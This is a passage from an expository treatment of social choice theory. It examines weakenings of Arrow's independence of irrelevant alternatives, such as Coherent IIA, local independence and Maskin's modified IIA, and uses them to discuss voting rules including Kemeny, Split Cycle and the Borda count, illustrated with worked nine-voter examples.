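Conversely, one can construct a suitable f from any rule that satisfies weak independence. For each pattern of individual preferences over x and y, let f rank x above y if the original rule does so at some profile with that pattern, and y above x if the original rule does that at some such profile. Weak independence guarantees that both cannot happen for the same pattern. If the original rule ties x and y at every profile with the pattern, let f tie them too. The original rule then differs from f only by turning some of f's strict preferences into ties.

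Majority voting with its cycles turned into ties belongs to this class for any number of alternatives, and it treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike. It also satisfies a weaker unanimity requirement that Coban and Sanver call weak Pareto optimality, under which society ranks x at least as high as y if everyone prefers x to y. This requirement permits the tie between x and y in the four-alternative example. The rules that satisfy both weak independence and weak Pareto optimality are those that one can construct from an f that never ranks y above x when everyone prefers x to y.

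In 1972, Robert Wilson studied rules that satisfy IIA itself and let society rank x at least as high as y at some profile, for any x and y. Even without the Pareto condition, such a rule must follow one person's strict preferences, reverse them, or tie all alternatives at every profile. Coban and Sanver conclude that dropping the Pareto condition has a dramatic effect under weak independence but little effect under IIA.

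### The cost in indecision

These rules can leave society undecided between two alternatives even when all its members prefer the same one. In the four-alternative example, all three voters prefer x to y, yet y is among the best alternatives in the social ranking. A group that picked among its best alternatives at random would choose y a quarter of the time. It could avoid this by first discarding any alternative that everyone ranks below some other one, but that step would be separate from the social ranking. Requiring the ranking itself to follow unanimous preferences at every profile would restore the Pareto condition, and the rule would then have a weak dictator.

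The rule that ties all alternatives at every profile satisfies weak independence and the weaker unanimity requirement and treats everyone equally, so these conditions do not guarantee any strict social preferences. Coban and Sanver therefore urge caution about their own positive result, and ask how far a rule can get from this universal tie. For a given f, the ranking with the fewest ties ties the alternatives in each cycle with one another and keeps every other strict preference. Coban and Sanver leave open which f without a dictator requires the fewest ties, but conjecture that it is pairwise majority voting.

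In small cases, the drawbacks of the majority version may be modest. Three voters ranking three alternatives without ties can form 216 profiles, of which only 12 produce a majority cycle. The rule gives a strict ranking at the other 204. The 12 cycles are also less serious than the one in the four-alternative example, because none of them includes a pair on which all the voters agree.

Another response to a cycle is to leave some pairs unranked, which gives up completeness. Holliday and Kelley show that a rule can then satisfy weak independence, the Pareto condition and transitivity without giving anyone a veto. One such rule ranks x above y if x beats y and everything that beats x also beats y. In the four-alternative example, it ranks x above y because only w beats x, and w also beats y. It leaves every other pair unranked, so it excludes y without choosing among x, z and w.

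### Relational independent decisiveness

Weak independence weakens both Arrow's premise and his conclusion. Denicolò (1998), in *Independent Decisiveness and the Arrow theorem*, instead found a condition strictly weaker than IIA that still implies a full dictator. This condition, relational independent decisiveness, essentially translates into social rankings a condition that Sen formulated in 1993 for choices from menus. Sakamoto and Tadenuma (2024), in *Independent Decisiveness, Dictatorship, and Inter-menu Consistency*, state Sen's condition formally in their own notation. Denicolò's version, for social rankings, reads as follows.

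Take a group G and two alternatives x and y. Suppose that for every profile in which all members of G prefer x to y, there is some profile with the same individual preferences over x and y at which society ranks x above y. Then society must rank x above y at every profile in which all members of G prefer x to y.

With three people, for example, person 1 prefers x to y in nine of the 27 possible patterns of preference over the pair. If society ranks x above y at least once under each of the nine, it must do so whenever person 1 prefers x. If one or more of the nine never produce that ranking, the condition requires nothing for person 1 on this pair. IIA is more demanding because it fixes the social ranking separately under each of the 27 patterns.

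The weaker condition is enough for Arrow's proof. Suppose that G decides x over y. In the usual construction, G ranks x first, y second and z third, while everyone else ranks y first. For every pattern of preferences between x and z in which all of G prefers x, this gives at least one profile where society ranks x above z. Denicolò's condition then implies that G decides x over z, and the same argument extends G's decisiveness to every other pair.

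The final step is to divide a group G that decides every pair into two parts, G₁ and G₂. Suppose that G₁ does not decide x over y and G₂ does not decide y over z. By Denicolò's condition, there is a pattern over x and y, with all of G₁ preferring x, under which society never ranks x above y. There is also a pattern over y and z, with all of G₂ preferring y, under which society never ranks y above z. A single profile can contain both patterns while everyone in G prefers x to z, because G₁ can put x on top and G₂ can put z at the bottom. Society then ranks z at least as high as y and y at least as high as x, so it ranks z at least as high as x. This contradicts the assumption that G decides x over z. One part must therefore decide a pair, and so every pair, and repeated division leaves a dictator.

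Neither Denicolò's condition nor weak independence implies the other. Every rule with a dictator satisfies Denicolò's condition. A group that includes the dictator always gets its way when its members agree. A group without the dictator never gets its way in patterns where the dictator opposes it, so the condition requires nothing for that group. One such rule makes person 1 a dictator and uses the Borda count to settle any ties in person 1's ranking. If person 1 is indifferent among all the alternatives, the others' ballots can produce the same reversal as in Maskin's example, so the rule violates weak independence as well as IIA. The rule that sometimes ties person 1's top two alternatives satisfies weak independence but has no dictator, so it violates Denicolò's condition.

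Quesada (2002), in *More on independent decisiveness and Arrow's theorem*, identifies an imprecision in Denicolò's proof and shows that, given unrestricted domain and the Pareto condition, any condition that can replace IIA in Arrow's theorem must imply relational independent decisiveness. This is because any such replacement would leave only rules with a dictator, and all of these satisfy relational independent decisiveness. This condition therefore isolates what Arrow's proof needs from IIA, but weakening IIA to it does not make a democratic rule possible.

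In *Weak independent decisiveness and the existence of a unique vetoer*, Cato (2015) weakens Sen's condition further and proves a similar result for vetoes. A social welfare function with the Pareto property satisfies the new condition exactly when the groups with blocking power form an ultrafilter. In a finite population, an ultrafilter consists of all the groups that contain one particular person, so exactly one individual has a veto.

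Sakamoto and Tadenuma return to Sen's original setting, in which a rule chooses directly from each menu. There, Sen's condition and the Pareto condition imply that every menu of three or more alternatives has a dictator, but the dictator can differ between menus. They argue that this need not be undemocratic, since a society might reasonably let one expert choose among health policies and another among transport policies. Deriving a single dictator for all these menus requires a further condition on consistency between menus.

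For ballots without ties, it is enough to require contraction consistency when the menus overlap. Suppose one person dictates the choice from the full set and another dictates the choice from a smaller menu that contains x and y. If the first person ranks x on top and everyone else ranks y on top, the group chooses x from the full set but y from the smaller menu. This violates contraction consistency because x is still available.

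## Independence conditions for majority-based voting rules

Majority voting satisfies IIA but can produce cycles. Several theorists have therefore looked for weaker independence conditions that a majority-based rule can satisfy while still giving a usable result. One small election with a cycle is enough to compare most of these conditions. Nine voters rank three candidates:

| Voters | Ranking |
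|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 3 | C, A, B |
| 2 | B, C, A |

A beats B by seven votes to two, B beats C by six to three, and C beats A by five to four. The margins of victory are 5, 3 and 1.

Under IIA, only the five-to-four vote may determine how society ranks A and C. Under the weaker conditions, the contests with B may also affect that ranking, but only in limited ways.

### Local independence and the Kemeny rule

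Local independence applies to rules that can rank any set of candidates, including those who remain after others drop out. Electowiki's *Local independence of irrelevant alternatives*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of voting methods, credits the condition to H. Peyton Young and A. Levenglick and divides it into two parts:

- deleting the last-placed candidate from all the ballots leaves the order of the others unchanged;
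- deleting the first-placed candidate from all the ballots leaves the order of the others unchanged.

Repeated deletions of this kind can isolate any block of neighbouring candidates, so the block must also keep its order. If a group ranks ten candidates, deleting all but the third, fourth and fifth cannot change the order of those three.

Electowiki treats local independence as equivalent to requiring that the higher of any two adjacent candidates in a ranking win an election between just those two. Local independence implies this requirement, but the converse fails. If a candidate D who loses to everyone is added to the nine-voter election, a rule could rank the candidates A, B, C, D but rank the first three B, C, A once D is removed. Both rankings meet the requirement because every candidate beats the one directly below, but removing the last candidate changes the order of the rest, which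 violates local independence.

John Kemeny's 1959 rule satisfies local independence. It chooses the ranking that has the fewest disagreements with the ballots, counting one disagreement each time a voter ranks a pair of candidates the other way.

| Ranking | Over A and B | Over A and C | Over B and C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 5 | 6 | 13 |
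| B, C, A | 7 | 4 | 3 | 14 |
| B, A, C | 7 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| C, B, A | 7 | 4 | 6 | 17 |

The Kemeny ranking is A, B, C. It overrides the narrowest of the three majorities, the one for C over A.

Deleting the first candidate in a Kemeny ranking does not change the order of the others. Suppose the ranking puts t first, followed by the others in the order r. The number of disagreements over pairs that include t is the same however the others are ordered below t. If some other order s had fewer disagreements than r, then t followed by s would have fewer than t followed by r, so t followed by r would not be the Kemeny ranking. Therefore r is still the best order once t is deleted. For example, with A on top, there are 2 + 5 = 7 disagreements over pairs that include A. Placing B above C adds 3 disagreements and placing C above B adds 6, so B stays above C when A is deleted. The same argument works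 for the last candidate.

Deleting B, which is ranked in the middle, reverses A and C. Five voters prefer C to A and four prefer A to C, so C now comes first. The substitution argument fails because swapping A and C while B stays between them also changes how each is ranked against B. Over the pairs that include B, the ranking C, B, A has 13 disagreements with voters, while A, B, C has 5.

If majority rule decides two-candidate elections, local independence requires each candidate in a ranking to beat or tie the one directly below. A candidate who beats all the others, known as a Condorcet winner, must therefore come first, since anyone directly above would have to beat or tie that candidate. The Borda count fails the condition. In Maskin's first profile, it ranks x first, y second and z third, but if z is deleted, y beats x by 55 votes to 45.

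Few methods satisfy local independence. Electowiki lists the Kemeny rule and Ranked Pairs among those that do, and the Schulze method (also called Beat Path) among those that do not. Ranked Pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, accepts majority results from the largest margin to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. In the example, it accepts A over B and B over C, skips C over A, and so ranks A, B, C.

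Beat Path compares chains of majority wins, where the strength of a chain is its smallest margin, and ranks x above y if the strongest chain from x to y is stronger than the strongest one back. It also gives A, B, C here, but a fourth candidate can expose the problem. Triple the electorate and add D as follows:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 12 | A, B, D, C |
| 9 | C, A, B, D |
| 4 | B, C, A, D |
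| 2 | B, D, C, A |

D beats C by one vote, but C beats A by 3 and A beats D by 23, which makes a chain of strength 3 from C to D. Beat Path therefore places C above D in its ranking, which is A, B, C, D. Deleting A removes the chain, and the ranking becomes B, D, C.

### Reasons for letting B count

Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, a report that became a journal article in 1978, argue for the Kemeny rule without starting from local independence. They show that it is the only rule that meets three conditions. Neutrality requires equal treatment of the alternatives. Consistency requires that if two separate committees have acceptable rankings in common, exactly those rankings are acceptable when the committees vote together. The third condition concerns adjacent alternatives. If a majority prefers x to y, no acceptable ranking puts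 y directly above x. If x and y tie, swapping them where they are adjacent turns one acceptable ranking into another.

Ranked Pairs can give a different ranking from the Kemeny rule with four candidates, so it must fail at least one of these conditions. Young and Levenglick also show that producing rankings matters here, because a rule that only picks winners, and picks the Condorcet winners whenever there are any, cannot be consistent if its domain includes even one profile without a Condorcet winner.

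In *Optimal Group Decisions*, Young contrasts two purposes of voting, finding a fair compromise between people with different values and finding the ranking most likely to be correct. He argues that, under suitable conditions, both lead to a method that Condorcet first proposed in rudimentary form, and that a slight weakening of IIA characterises this method.

The second purpose gives a clear reason to use information about B. Imagine that the candidates have a true order and that each voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability p, greater than one half. For a given true order with d disagreements, the probability of the nine ballots is proportional to

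p²⁷⁻ᵈ(1 − p)ᵈ,

because nine voters each judge three pairs. The order with the fewest disagreements, which is the Kemeny ranking, makes the ballots most probable. If p is 0.6, they are 2.25 times as probable under A, B, C as under C, A, B, the next best. The large majorities for A over B and for B over C are indirect evidence that A is better than C, and they outweigh the single vote the other way. Deleting B throws this evidence away.

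This argument is persuasive for a panel of experts judging a matter of fact. If the ballots express tastes, there is no true order, so B's results can't be evidence of one, and the five voters who prefer C to A can reasonably ask why they should lose to the other four.

### Deleting a candidate as a change of profile

Local independence is an interprofile condition in Fishburn's sense, even though no voter changes their mind when a candidate drops out. A profile lists rankings of a particular set of candidates, so the nine ballots over A, B and C become a different profile when B is struck out. A rule assigns a social ranking to each profile, and local independence restricts how the two rankings are related.

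The recombination test confirms this. Let f copy voter 1's ranking for every set of candidates, and let g copy voter 2's. Both satisfy local independence. Let h copy voter 1's ranking when there are three candidates and voter 2's when there are two. Suppose voter 1 ranks A, B, C and voter 2 ranks B, C, A. Then h ranks A above B when all three candidates are present, but B above A when C, the last candidate in h's ranking, is removed, so h violates local independence.

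The answer would be different if a set of ballots and all its restrictions counted as a single profile. Then h could not switch voters between the full and shortened ballots, and local independence would pass the test, as conditions on choices from different menus did. Under either definition of a profile, recounting one election's ballots can reveal a violation of local independence, whereas revealing a violation of IIA requires a second set of ballots.

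Rule h also satisfies Arrow's IIA for each set of candidates taken separately, so IIA in that form does not imply local independence. The stronger requirement that a recount after candidates leave never change the order of those who remain does imply local independence, because local independence is that requirement restricted to candidates who leave from the top or bottom of the ranking.

### Coherent IIA and Split Cycle

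Holliday and Pacuit weaken IIA in a different way because they object that it ignores context. They call overlooking how cyclic a profile is "The Fallacy of IIA", and they compare defeat to tallness, since whether someone counts as tall depends on who else is in the comparison.

The nine-voter election shows the difference a cycle makes. If the two voters who rank B, C, A move C to the top, the cycle disappears, even though nobody has changed their ranking of A and C.

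| | Original ballots | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 voters | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 3 voters | C, A, B | C, A, B |
| 2 voters | B, C, A | C, B, A |
| A against B | A wins by 5 | A wins by 5 |
| B against C | B wins by 3 | C wins by 1 |
| C against A | C wins by 1 | C wins by 1 |
| Kemeny ranking | A, B, C | C, A, B |

The Kemeny rule reverses the ranking of A and C, so it violates weak independence as well as IIA. Holliday and Pacuit want to rule out such reversals but let society withhold judgement in the first profile.

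Their condition uses the margin graph of a profile, which has an arrow from the winner to the loser of each majority contest, labelled with the margin. Coherent IIA states the following. Suppose that x defeats y in a profile P, and that P′ is a profile in which

- every voter ranks x and y the same way as in P, and
- the margin graph comes from that of P by deleting zero or more candidates other than x and y, and by deleting or reducing the margins on zero or more arrows other than the one between x and y.

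Then x still defeats y in P′.

Such changes cannot create or strengthen a cycle, so they give no new reason to doubt that x defeats y. The condition works in one direction only. If C defeats A when there is no cycle, the condition does not imply anything about the profile with the cycle, because reaching that profile requires a new arrow from B to C. Coherent IIA is also an interprofile condition, and it implies weak independence. If two profiles agree on x and y, deleting all other candidates from either leaves the same two-candidate election. Any defeat between x and y must still hold after the deletion, so x cannot defeat y in one profile while y defeats x in the other.

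Holliday and Pacuit's preferred rule, Split Cycle, satisfies the condition. In each majority cycle, it discards the wins with the smallest margin. The remaining wins count as defeats. Equivalently, x defeats y if x beats y by a margin larger than the smallest margin in each cycle that contains them both.

With the original ballots, C's one-vote win over A is the smallest margin in the cycle, so C does not defeat A. A defeats B and B defeats C, which leaves A as the only undefeated candidate, and A wins. After the two voters move C to the top, there is no cycle, so the same one-vote margin is enough for C to defeat A. C also defeats B and wins. Deleting B from the original ballots removes the cycle too, and C again defeats A. The rule that turns every cycle into a tie would also discard A's five-vote win over B in the original ballots.

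C's win over A must be discarded because keeping it can leave no winner. Suppose a rule satisfies Coherent IIA and lets C defeat A with the original ballots. Consider another nine-voter profile in which two voters rank the candidates in the order ABC, two BCA, two CAB, and one each ACB, BAC and CBA. All three margins in the cycle are now 1. Five voters still prefer C to A and four prefer A to C, so one can assign the ballots without changing anyone's ranking of those two. The new margin graph differs from the old one only in that the other two margins are smaller, so C still defeats A by Coherent IIA. But the profile is symmetrical, so a rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike must also let A defeat B and B defeat C, which leaves every candidate defeated and no possible winner.

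The same argument cannot remove A's win over B, because reducing the other margins never brings them up to 5.

Holliday and Pacuit generalise this reasoning into a theorem. Besides Coherent IIA, it uses five further conditions:

1. The rule treats all voters alike and all candidates alike.
2. Some candidate is always undefeated.
3. Replacing each voter with two identical voters preserves every defeat.
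4. In a two-candidate election, extra support for x never costs x a victory.
5. Adding two voters with exactly opposite rankings changes nothing.

Split Cycle satisfies all six conditions. Other rules do too, including the rule under which no candidate ever defeats another, but every defeat under any of these rules is also a defeat under Split Cycle.

Coherent IIA also limits spoilers, which are losing candidates whose presence changes who wins. Suppose that a is undefeated when b is absent, and that b does not beat a head-to-head. Given equal treatment and condition 4, a must remain undefeated when b enters. Under these conditions, only a candidate with a majority over a can defeat a, so b cannot. If some other candidate c defeated a after b entered, Coherent IIA would imply that c also defeats a without b, which contradicts the assumption that a is undefeated when b is absent.

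The 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, shows what this prevents. Bob Kiss won under instant runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places. But majorities preferred Andy Montroll to each of the other candidates, including Kiss, and Montroll would have beaten Kiss if the Republican, Kurt Wright, had not run. In the nine-voter example, B's presence changes the winner from C to A, but B is not a spoiler in this sense because B beats C by three votes.

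These arguments assume that majorities should decide each contest, which a supporter of the Borda count need not accept. Holliday and Pacuit discuss a four-voter profile in which the Borda count ranks x above y although three of the four voters prefer y. Changes to other margins then reverse the result, which violates Coherent IIA. They conclude that the original ranking of x above y was the mistake. Someone who takes the fourth voter's wide gap between x and y as a sign of strong preference will not consider that ranking a mistake.

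### Giving up a complete and transitive ranking

Split Cycle does not produce a social ranking in Arrow's sense. With the original ballots, A defeats B and B defeats C, but A does not defeat C, so defeat is not transitive. In the strict part of any complete and transitive ranking, if x is above y, then every third candidate z is either below x or above y. Defeat also lacks this property, since A defeats B, but A does not defeat C and C does not defeat B. Holliday and Pacuit require only that defeat never form a cycle, which guarantees that some candidate is undefeated.

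Weakening IIA would not be enough without also weakening this requirement. Coherent IIA implies weak independence, so under the Pareto condition one voter would still have a veto, by the corrected version of Baigent's theorem.

Keeping IIA and requiring only that there be no cycles would not work either. In 1977 Julian Blau and Rajat Deb studied rules that meet these two requirements, treat candidates alike and never penalise extra support. They proved that if the voters are divided into as many groups as there are candidates, at least one group has a veto. With five candidates, a rule that also treats voters alike must therefore give a veto to every group containing a fifth of the voters. If there are at least as many candidates as voters, some single voter has a veto.

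Arrow defended completeness by arguing that society has to choose something. Holliday and Kelley reply that he considered only choosing an alternative at least as good as all the others. A group can instead choose among the alternatives that nothing defeats, which doesn't require a complete ranking. They add that leaving two options unranked is different from declaring them equally good. Unranked options may call for more deliberation, while equally good ones may justify tossing a coin.

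Incompleteness can still lead to violations of path independence, the requirement that the final choice not depend on how a group divides the decision into stages. Suppose that under Split Cycle, A defeats B and B defeats C on the original ballots, but neither A nor C defeats the other. A direct choice from all three gives A alone. If the group applies the same defeats in stages, first choosing A from A and B and then comparing A with C, both A and C survive. Arrow considered path independence an important reason for demanding an ordering.

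Holliday and Kelley answer with a variation on the example in which A beats B by 3 instead of 5. B then loses by the same margin as C and wins by a larger margin than C does. When all three candidates are available, it would be unfair to B's supporters to include C among the winners but not B. Yet it seems acceptable for A alone to win against B, and for C to be among the winners when only A and C are available. Path independence makes these three judgements incompatible, because choosing in stages eliminates B first and then includes C among the winners. They conclude that fairness between three candidates cannot always be assessed in two separate steps.

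A group can also keep path independence by using the covering rule, Holliday and Kelley's earlier example of a transitive rule without a veto. However, this rule leaves all three candidates unranked in the nine-voter example. Split Cycle is more decisive there, but it too can leave several candidates undefeated, and the group then needs a tiebreaker.

### The advantage-standard model

Wesley Holliday and Mikayla Kelley describe a larger family of rules that separate a candidate's lead from the lead the candidate needs. For each profile and each x and y, their model uses two numbers:

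- Advantage(x, y) depends only on how voters rank x and y, and Advantage(y, x) is its negative;
- Standard(x, y) depends only on the rest of the profile and is never below zero.

Society strictly prefers x to y exactly when Advantage(x, y) > Standard(x, y). A rule fits the model if some choice of these two functions reproduces all its strict preferences.

Majority voting fits this model, with the margin as the advantage and a standard that is always zero. Every rule that satisfies IIA fits in a similar way. For Split Cycle, the advantage is again the margin. The standard for x against y depends on the chains of majority wins that lead from y back to x. Each chain has a smallest margin, and the standard is the largest of these, or zero if there is no such chain.

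| Contest | Advantage | Chain back | Standard | Defeat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, original ballots | 5 | B beats C by 3, C beats A by 1 | 1 | yes |
| B over C, original ballots | 3 | C beats A by 1, A beats B by 5 | 1 | yes |
| C over A, original ballots | 1 | A beats B by 5, B beats C by 3 | 3 | no |
| C over A, after two voters move C up | 1 | none | 0 | yes |

Holliday and Kelley prove that a rule fits the model exactly when it satisfies weak independence and a condition they call orderability. Orderability requires that the patterns of individual preference that can put x above y can be put in a single order from weaker to stronger. If x is above y under one pattern, x must stay above y when a stronger pattern replaces that pattern and the rest of the profile is unchanged.

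The Dodgson rule fails this condition. It scores each candidate by the minimum number of swaps between adjacent candidates on the ballots needed to make that candidate a Condorcet winner. In two 43-voter examples, the same change in how voters rank x and z helps z in one and harms z in the other.

Ranked Pairs fits the model only if one leaves out the rankings that follow by transitivity. With the original ballots, it accepts A over B and B over C. Adding A over C would complete the ranking, but after the two voters move C up, Ranked Pairs puts C above A. The completed version would therefore reverse A and C, as the Kemeny rule does. Completeness conflicts with protection against reversals here, because a rule that ranks A above C with the original ballots cannot follow the majority after the change without reversing them.

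The model lets the standard depend on the other ballots in almost any way, so it keeps little of Arrow's practical case for IIA, which rested on the resources needed to gather information. But it can explain why, under some rules, a new voter cannot cause their first choice to lose. Suppose that the advantage is the margin and that one ballot can change the standard by at most 1. A new voter who ranks x first lowers y's margin over x by 1, while the standard that y has to exceed falls by at most 1. If y did not defeat x before, y does not defeat x now, so the new voter cannot cause x to lose. This holds for Split Cycle but not for Ranked Pairs or the covering rule.

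### Independence of irrelevant defeats

In 1980, Ariel Rubinstein used another weakening of IIA to characterise the Copeland ranking. His condition lets the social ranking of A and B depend on how each does against C and D, but not on how C does against D. Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method for Final Four and Final Five elections*, calls this condition independence of irrelevant defeats and adapts it to rules that choose winners from the margins. Under the adapted condition, if A is the only winner and only one margin changes, between two candidates other than A and B, then B must not become the only winner.

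This too is an interprofile condition, but it has no effect with three candidates, because every contest involves A or B and so no margin is irrelevant to both. It begins to matter with four candidates, the number in Alaska's general elections, which use instant runoff voting. Holliday proposes a different rule for such "Final Four" elections. It elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins and breaks ties by choosing the tied candidate with the smallest head-to-head loss. In the nine-voter example, each candidate has one win, so the rule elects A, whose loss is by only one vote.

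Adding a fourth candidate, D, to the example shows how a similar rule can fail the condition. The margins among A, B and C stay the same, and D loses to A by 9 and to C by 7. B can either beat D or lose to D.

| | D beats B by 11 | B beats D by 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates with two wins | A, C | A, B, C |
| Smallest loss among them | A, by 1 | A, by 1 |
| Winner under Holliday's rule | A | A |
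| Winner under the variant | C | A |
| Kemeny ranking | C, A, D, B | A, B, C, D |

The variant elects the candidate who beats all the others tied for the most wins, if there is one. When only A and C are tied, C wins because C beats A. When B joins the tie, the three form a cycle, so the variant elects the candidate with the smallest loss within the group, which is A. Changing the result between B and D has therefore changed the winner from C to A. The Kemeny rule fails in the same way, although it satisfies local independence.

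Holliday proves that five conditions, including independence of irrelevant defeats, together determine his rule when there are at most four candidates and no two margins are equal.

- Proximity to Condorcet: if improving one of A's margins by some amount would make A a Condorcet winner, but improving all of B's margins by that amount would not do the same for B, then B is not the only winner.
- Win monotonicity: the winner still wins if one of their victories and one of another candidate's victories over some third candidate grow by the same amount.
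- Win dominance: B cannot win if A beats B and also beats everyone B beats, by at least as much.
- Rare ties: if all margins differ, there is one winner.

He considers win dominance the least compelling of the five, since it can exclude a candidate whose losses are all small.

With five candidates, each can have two wins and two losses, which raises the new question of which losses to compare. Suppose that A loses by 6 and by 2, B loses both times by 4, and the other three candidates lose by more. Holliday's earlier proposal compared worst losses and elected B. His 2025 version compares smallest losses and elects A. Reversing A's two-vote loss would make A the sole candidate with the most wins. To characterise this version, Holliday replaces proximity to Condorcet with proximity to being the sole candidate with the most wins, and adds immunity to spoilers. He admits that the new proximity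 condition will not convince anyone who doubts that the candidate with the most wins should be elected.

The condition can also conflict with the reasoning behind Split Cycle. Suppose that D beats C and A, C beats A and B, and A beats B, and that C's win over A is the narrowest. If D also beats B, there is no cycle, and C defeats A. If B beats D instead, there is a cycle (A beats B, B beats D, D beats C, and C beats A), so Split Cycle discards C's win over A. Under Rubinstein's original condition, the contest between B and D is irrelevant to A and C, but Holliday and Pacuit consider it relevant because it determines whether the majorities form a cycle.

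In practice these rules would seldom disagree, because they all elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. Among more than 300 American political elections with ranked ballots and at least three candidates, Holliday knows of only two without a Condorcet winner.

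## Maskin's modified independence and the Borda count

Majority-based rules count a preference for x over y equally whether the voter ranks y just below x or at the bottom of a long ballot. The economist Eric Maskin proposed a weaker version of IIA that lets a rule treat these two cases differently. The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this version together with some familiar conditions.

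### Modified independence

Modified independence of irrelevant alternatives (MIIA) concerns two profiles and a pair of alternatives x and y. It applies if, from one profile to the other, no individual changes

- their preference between x and y, or
- how many alternatives they place between the two.

Society must then keep its own ranking of x and y unchanged too. Under IIA the first requirement is enough, so IIA implies MIIA.

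The Borda count satisfies MIIA. A voter who ranks x above y with k alternatives in between gives x exactly k + 1 more points than y. If each voter's k and order of x and y stay the same, so does the total point difference between x and y. In the two-profile example in which the Borda count violates IIA, 45% of voters move z out from between x and y, so MIIA does not apply.

Maskin (2020), in *A modified version of Arrow's IIA condition*, gave a weaker form of the condition, which applies only if the same alternatives, not just the same number, lie between x and y. With three alternatives the two forms are identical, because only z can lie between x and y.

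MIIA is an interprofile condition. Suppose rule f copies person 1's ranking and rule g copies person 2's. Both satisfy IIA and therefore MIIA. Now suppose person 1 ranks x, y, z and person 2 ranks y, x, z, and both then move z to the top. A rule that follows f before the move and g after it violates MIIA, because it reverses x and y even though each person still ranks them as before, with nothing between them.

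MIIA neither implies weak independence nor follows from it. The Borda count satisfies MIIA but can reverse a strict social ranking, which both weak independence and Holliday and Pacuit's Coherent IIA forbid. Conversely, the rule that copies person 1's ranking but sometimes ties person 1's top two alternatives satisfies weak independence but violates MIIA, because person 1 can break the tie by moving a third alternative from below the pair to above it.

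### Vote splitting

Maskin accepts that IIA has a compelling justification in elections, since it prevents similar candidates from splitting the vote. His example comes from the 2016 Republican primaries, many of which used plurality voting.

| | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of voters | Trump, Kasich, Rubio | Trump, Kasich, Rubio |
| 25% of voters | Rubio, Kasich, Trump | Kasich, Trump, Rubio |
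| 35% of voters | Kasich, Trump, Rubio | Kasich, Trump, Rubio |
| Plurality winner | Trump, with 40% | Kasich, with 60% |
| Borda score of Kasich | 235 | 260 |
| Borda score of Trump | 215 | 240 |

In the first profile, 60% of voters prefer Kasich to Trump, but Trump wins because Kasich and Rubio split the other first-place votes. In the second, Rubio's supporters have moved him to the bottom and Kasich wins, although nobody has changed their ranking of Kasich and Trump. Almost any reasonable rule puts Kasich above Trump in the second profile, so under IIA it must also do so in the first.

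MIIA has the same effect here, because no voter places Rubio between Kasich and Trump in either profile. Plurality voting therefore violates MIIA. Under the Borda count, Kasich leads Trump by 20 points per hundred voters in both profiles.

Runoff voting, in which the top two candidates go to a second round unless someone has a majority of first places, also violates MIIA. If the middle group has 35% of the voters and the last group 25%, then in the first profile Kasich comes third and drops out, and Trump beats Rubio by 65% to 35%. In the second profile, Kasich wins outright with 60%. MIIA is therefore enough to prevent this kind of vote splitting, without the full strength of IIA.

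### Evidence about intensity

Maskin objects that IIA discards evidence about how strongly people feel. An outside observer who sees a voter's ranking of x, y and z, but not the utilities u(x), u(y) and u(z) behind it, treats these utilities as random draws from an unknown joint distribution. Maskin assumes that this distribution is exchangeable, meaning that permuting the three alternatives changes no probability, because a society may adopt its rule long before it knows what the alternatives will be and so has no basis for treating them differently. He then proves that the expected distance between u(x) and u(y) is larger if z lies between x and y in the ranking than if it does not.

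The proof compares different ways of assigning the same three utility levels. Suppose the levels are 10, 6 and 0, and the voter prefers x to y.

- If z is between them, the gap is 10 − 0 = 10.
- If z is below both, the gap is 10 − 6 = 4.
- If z is above both, the gap is 6 − 0 = 6.

Exchangeability makes these assignments equally likely. The gap is largest when z lies between the pair, whatever the three levels are, so it is also largest in expectation. The observer does not know the levels and so cannot tell whether the gap is larger with z above the pair or below it. Maskin concludes that the observer can infer nothing else of this kind, and that MIIA therefore relaxes IIA exactly as far as needed to allow for this evidence.

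A short calculation also supports the Borda count's weights when there are three alternatives. Since z is equally likely to be above or below the other two, the average gap when z is not in between is (4 + 6)/2 = 5, half the gap of 10 when it is. The ratio is the same for any three levels, and it matches the Borda count, which gives x a lead of one point when z is not in between and two points when it is. With four alternatives the match is only approximate. For the levels 10, 2, 1 and 0, the average gap is 3.3 between neighbours, 5.5 with one alternative in between and 10 with two, whereas weights of 1, 2 and 3 would correspond to 3.3, 6.7 and 10.

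These inferences concern one person's utilities at a time, so they do not show that one voter who ranks x two places above y should cancel two voters who rank y one place above x, as happens under the Borda count. Maskin points out that none of his conditions mentions comparisons between people, and that this comparison arises only when a rule has to meet all of them together.

He prefers such indirect evidence to asking people for their utilities. An experimenter can check a reported ranking by offering the person a choice, but cannot check a reported intensity in a similar way. People also have an incentive to exaggerate the intensity of their preferences, even when there are only two alternatives.

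### Maskin's theorem

The theorem assumes a continuum of voters, one for each number from 0 to 1, so that only the shares of voters with each ranking matter. Individual rankings contain no ties, but social rankings may. A social welfare function is the Borda count if and only if it satisfies unrestricted domain, MIIA and the following five conditions:

- Anonymity: the rule treats all voters alike.
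- Neutrality: the rule treats all alternatives alike.
- Positive responsiveness: if x rises relative to y on some ballots, x does not fall relative to y in the social ranking. If the two were tied and a positive share of voters switched from preferring y to preferring x, then x moves strictly above y.
- Ranking consistency: if the population consists of separate groups that all produce the same social ranking, without ties, then the top alternative in that ranking is also the sole top alternative for the whole population.
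- Continuity: the set of profiles at which x is socially at least as high as y is closed, so the social ranking cannot jump from x above y to y above x without passing through a tie.

Anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness extend the conditions that Kenneth May used in 1952 to characterise majority voting between two alternatives. Instant runoff voting and the Copeland and Kemeny rules all satisfy ranking consistency, which is much weaker than the consistency condition that H. Peyton Young used in 1974 to characterise the Borda count.

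Apart from unrestricted domain, which fixes the set of profiles, all the listed conditions are interprofile. The Pareto condition, which is intraprofile, follows from them, and so does non-dictatorship. None of the listed conditions is redundant, since dropping any one of them admits another rule:

| Condition dropped | A rule that satisfies the rest |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Majority voting on a domain without cycles |
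| MIIA | Instant runoff voting |
| Anonymity | A Borda count in which some voters' points have more weight |
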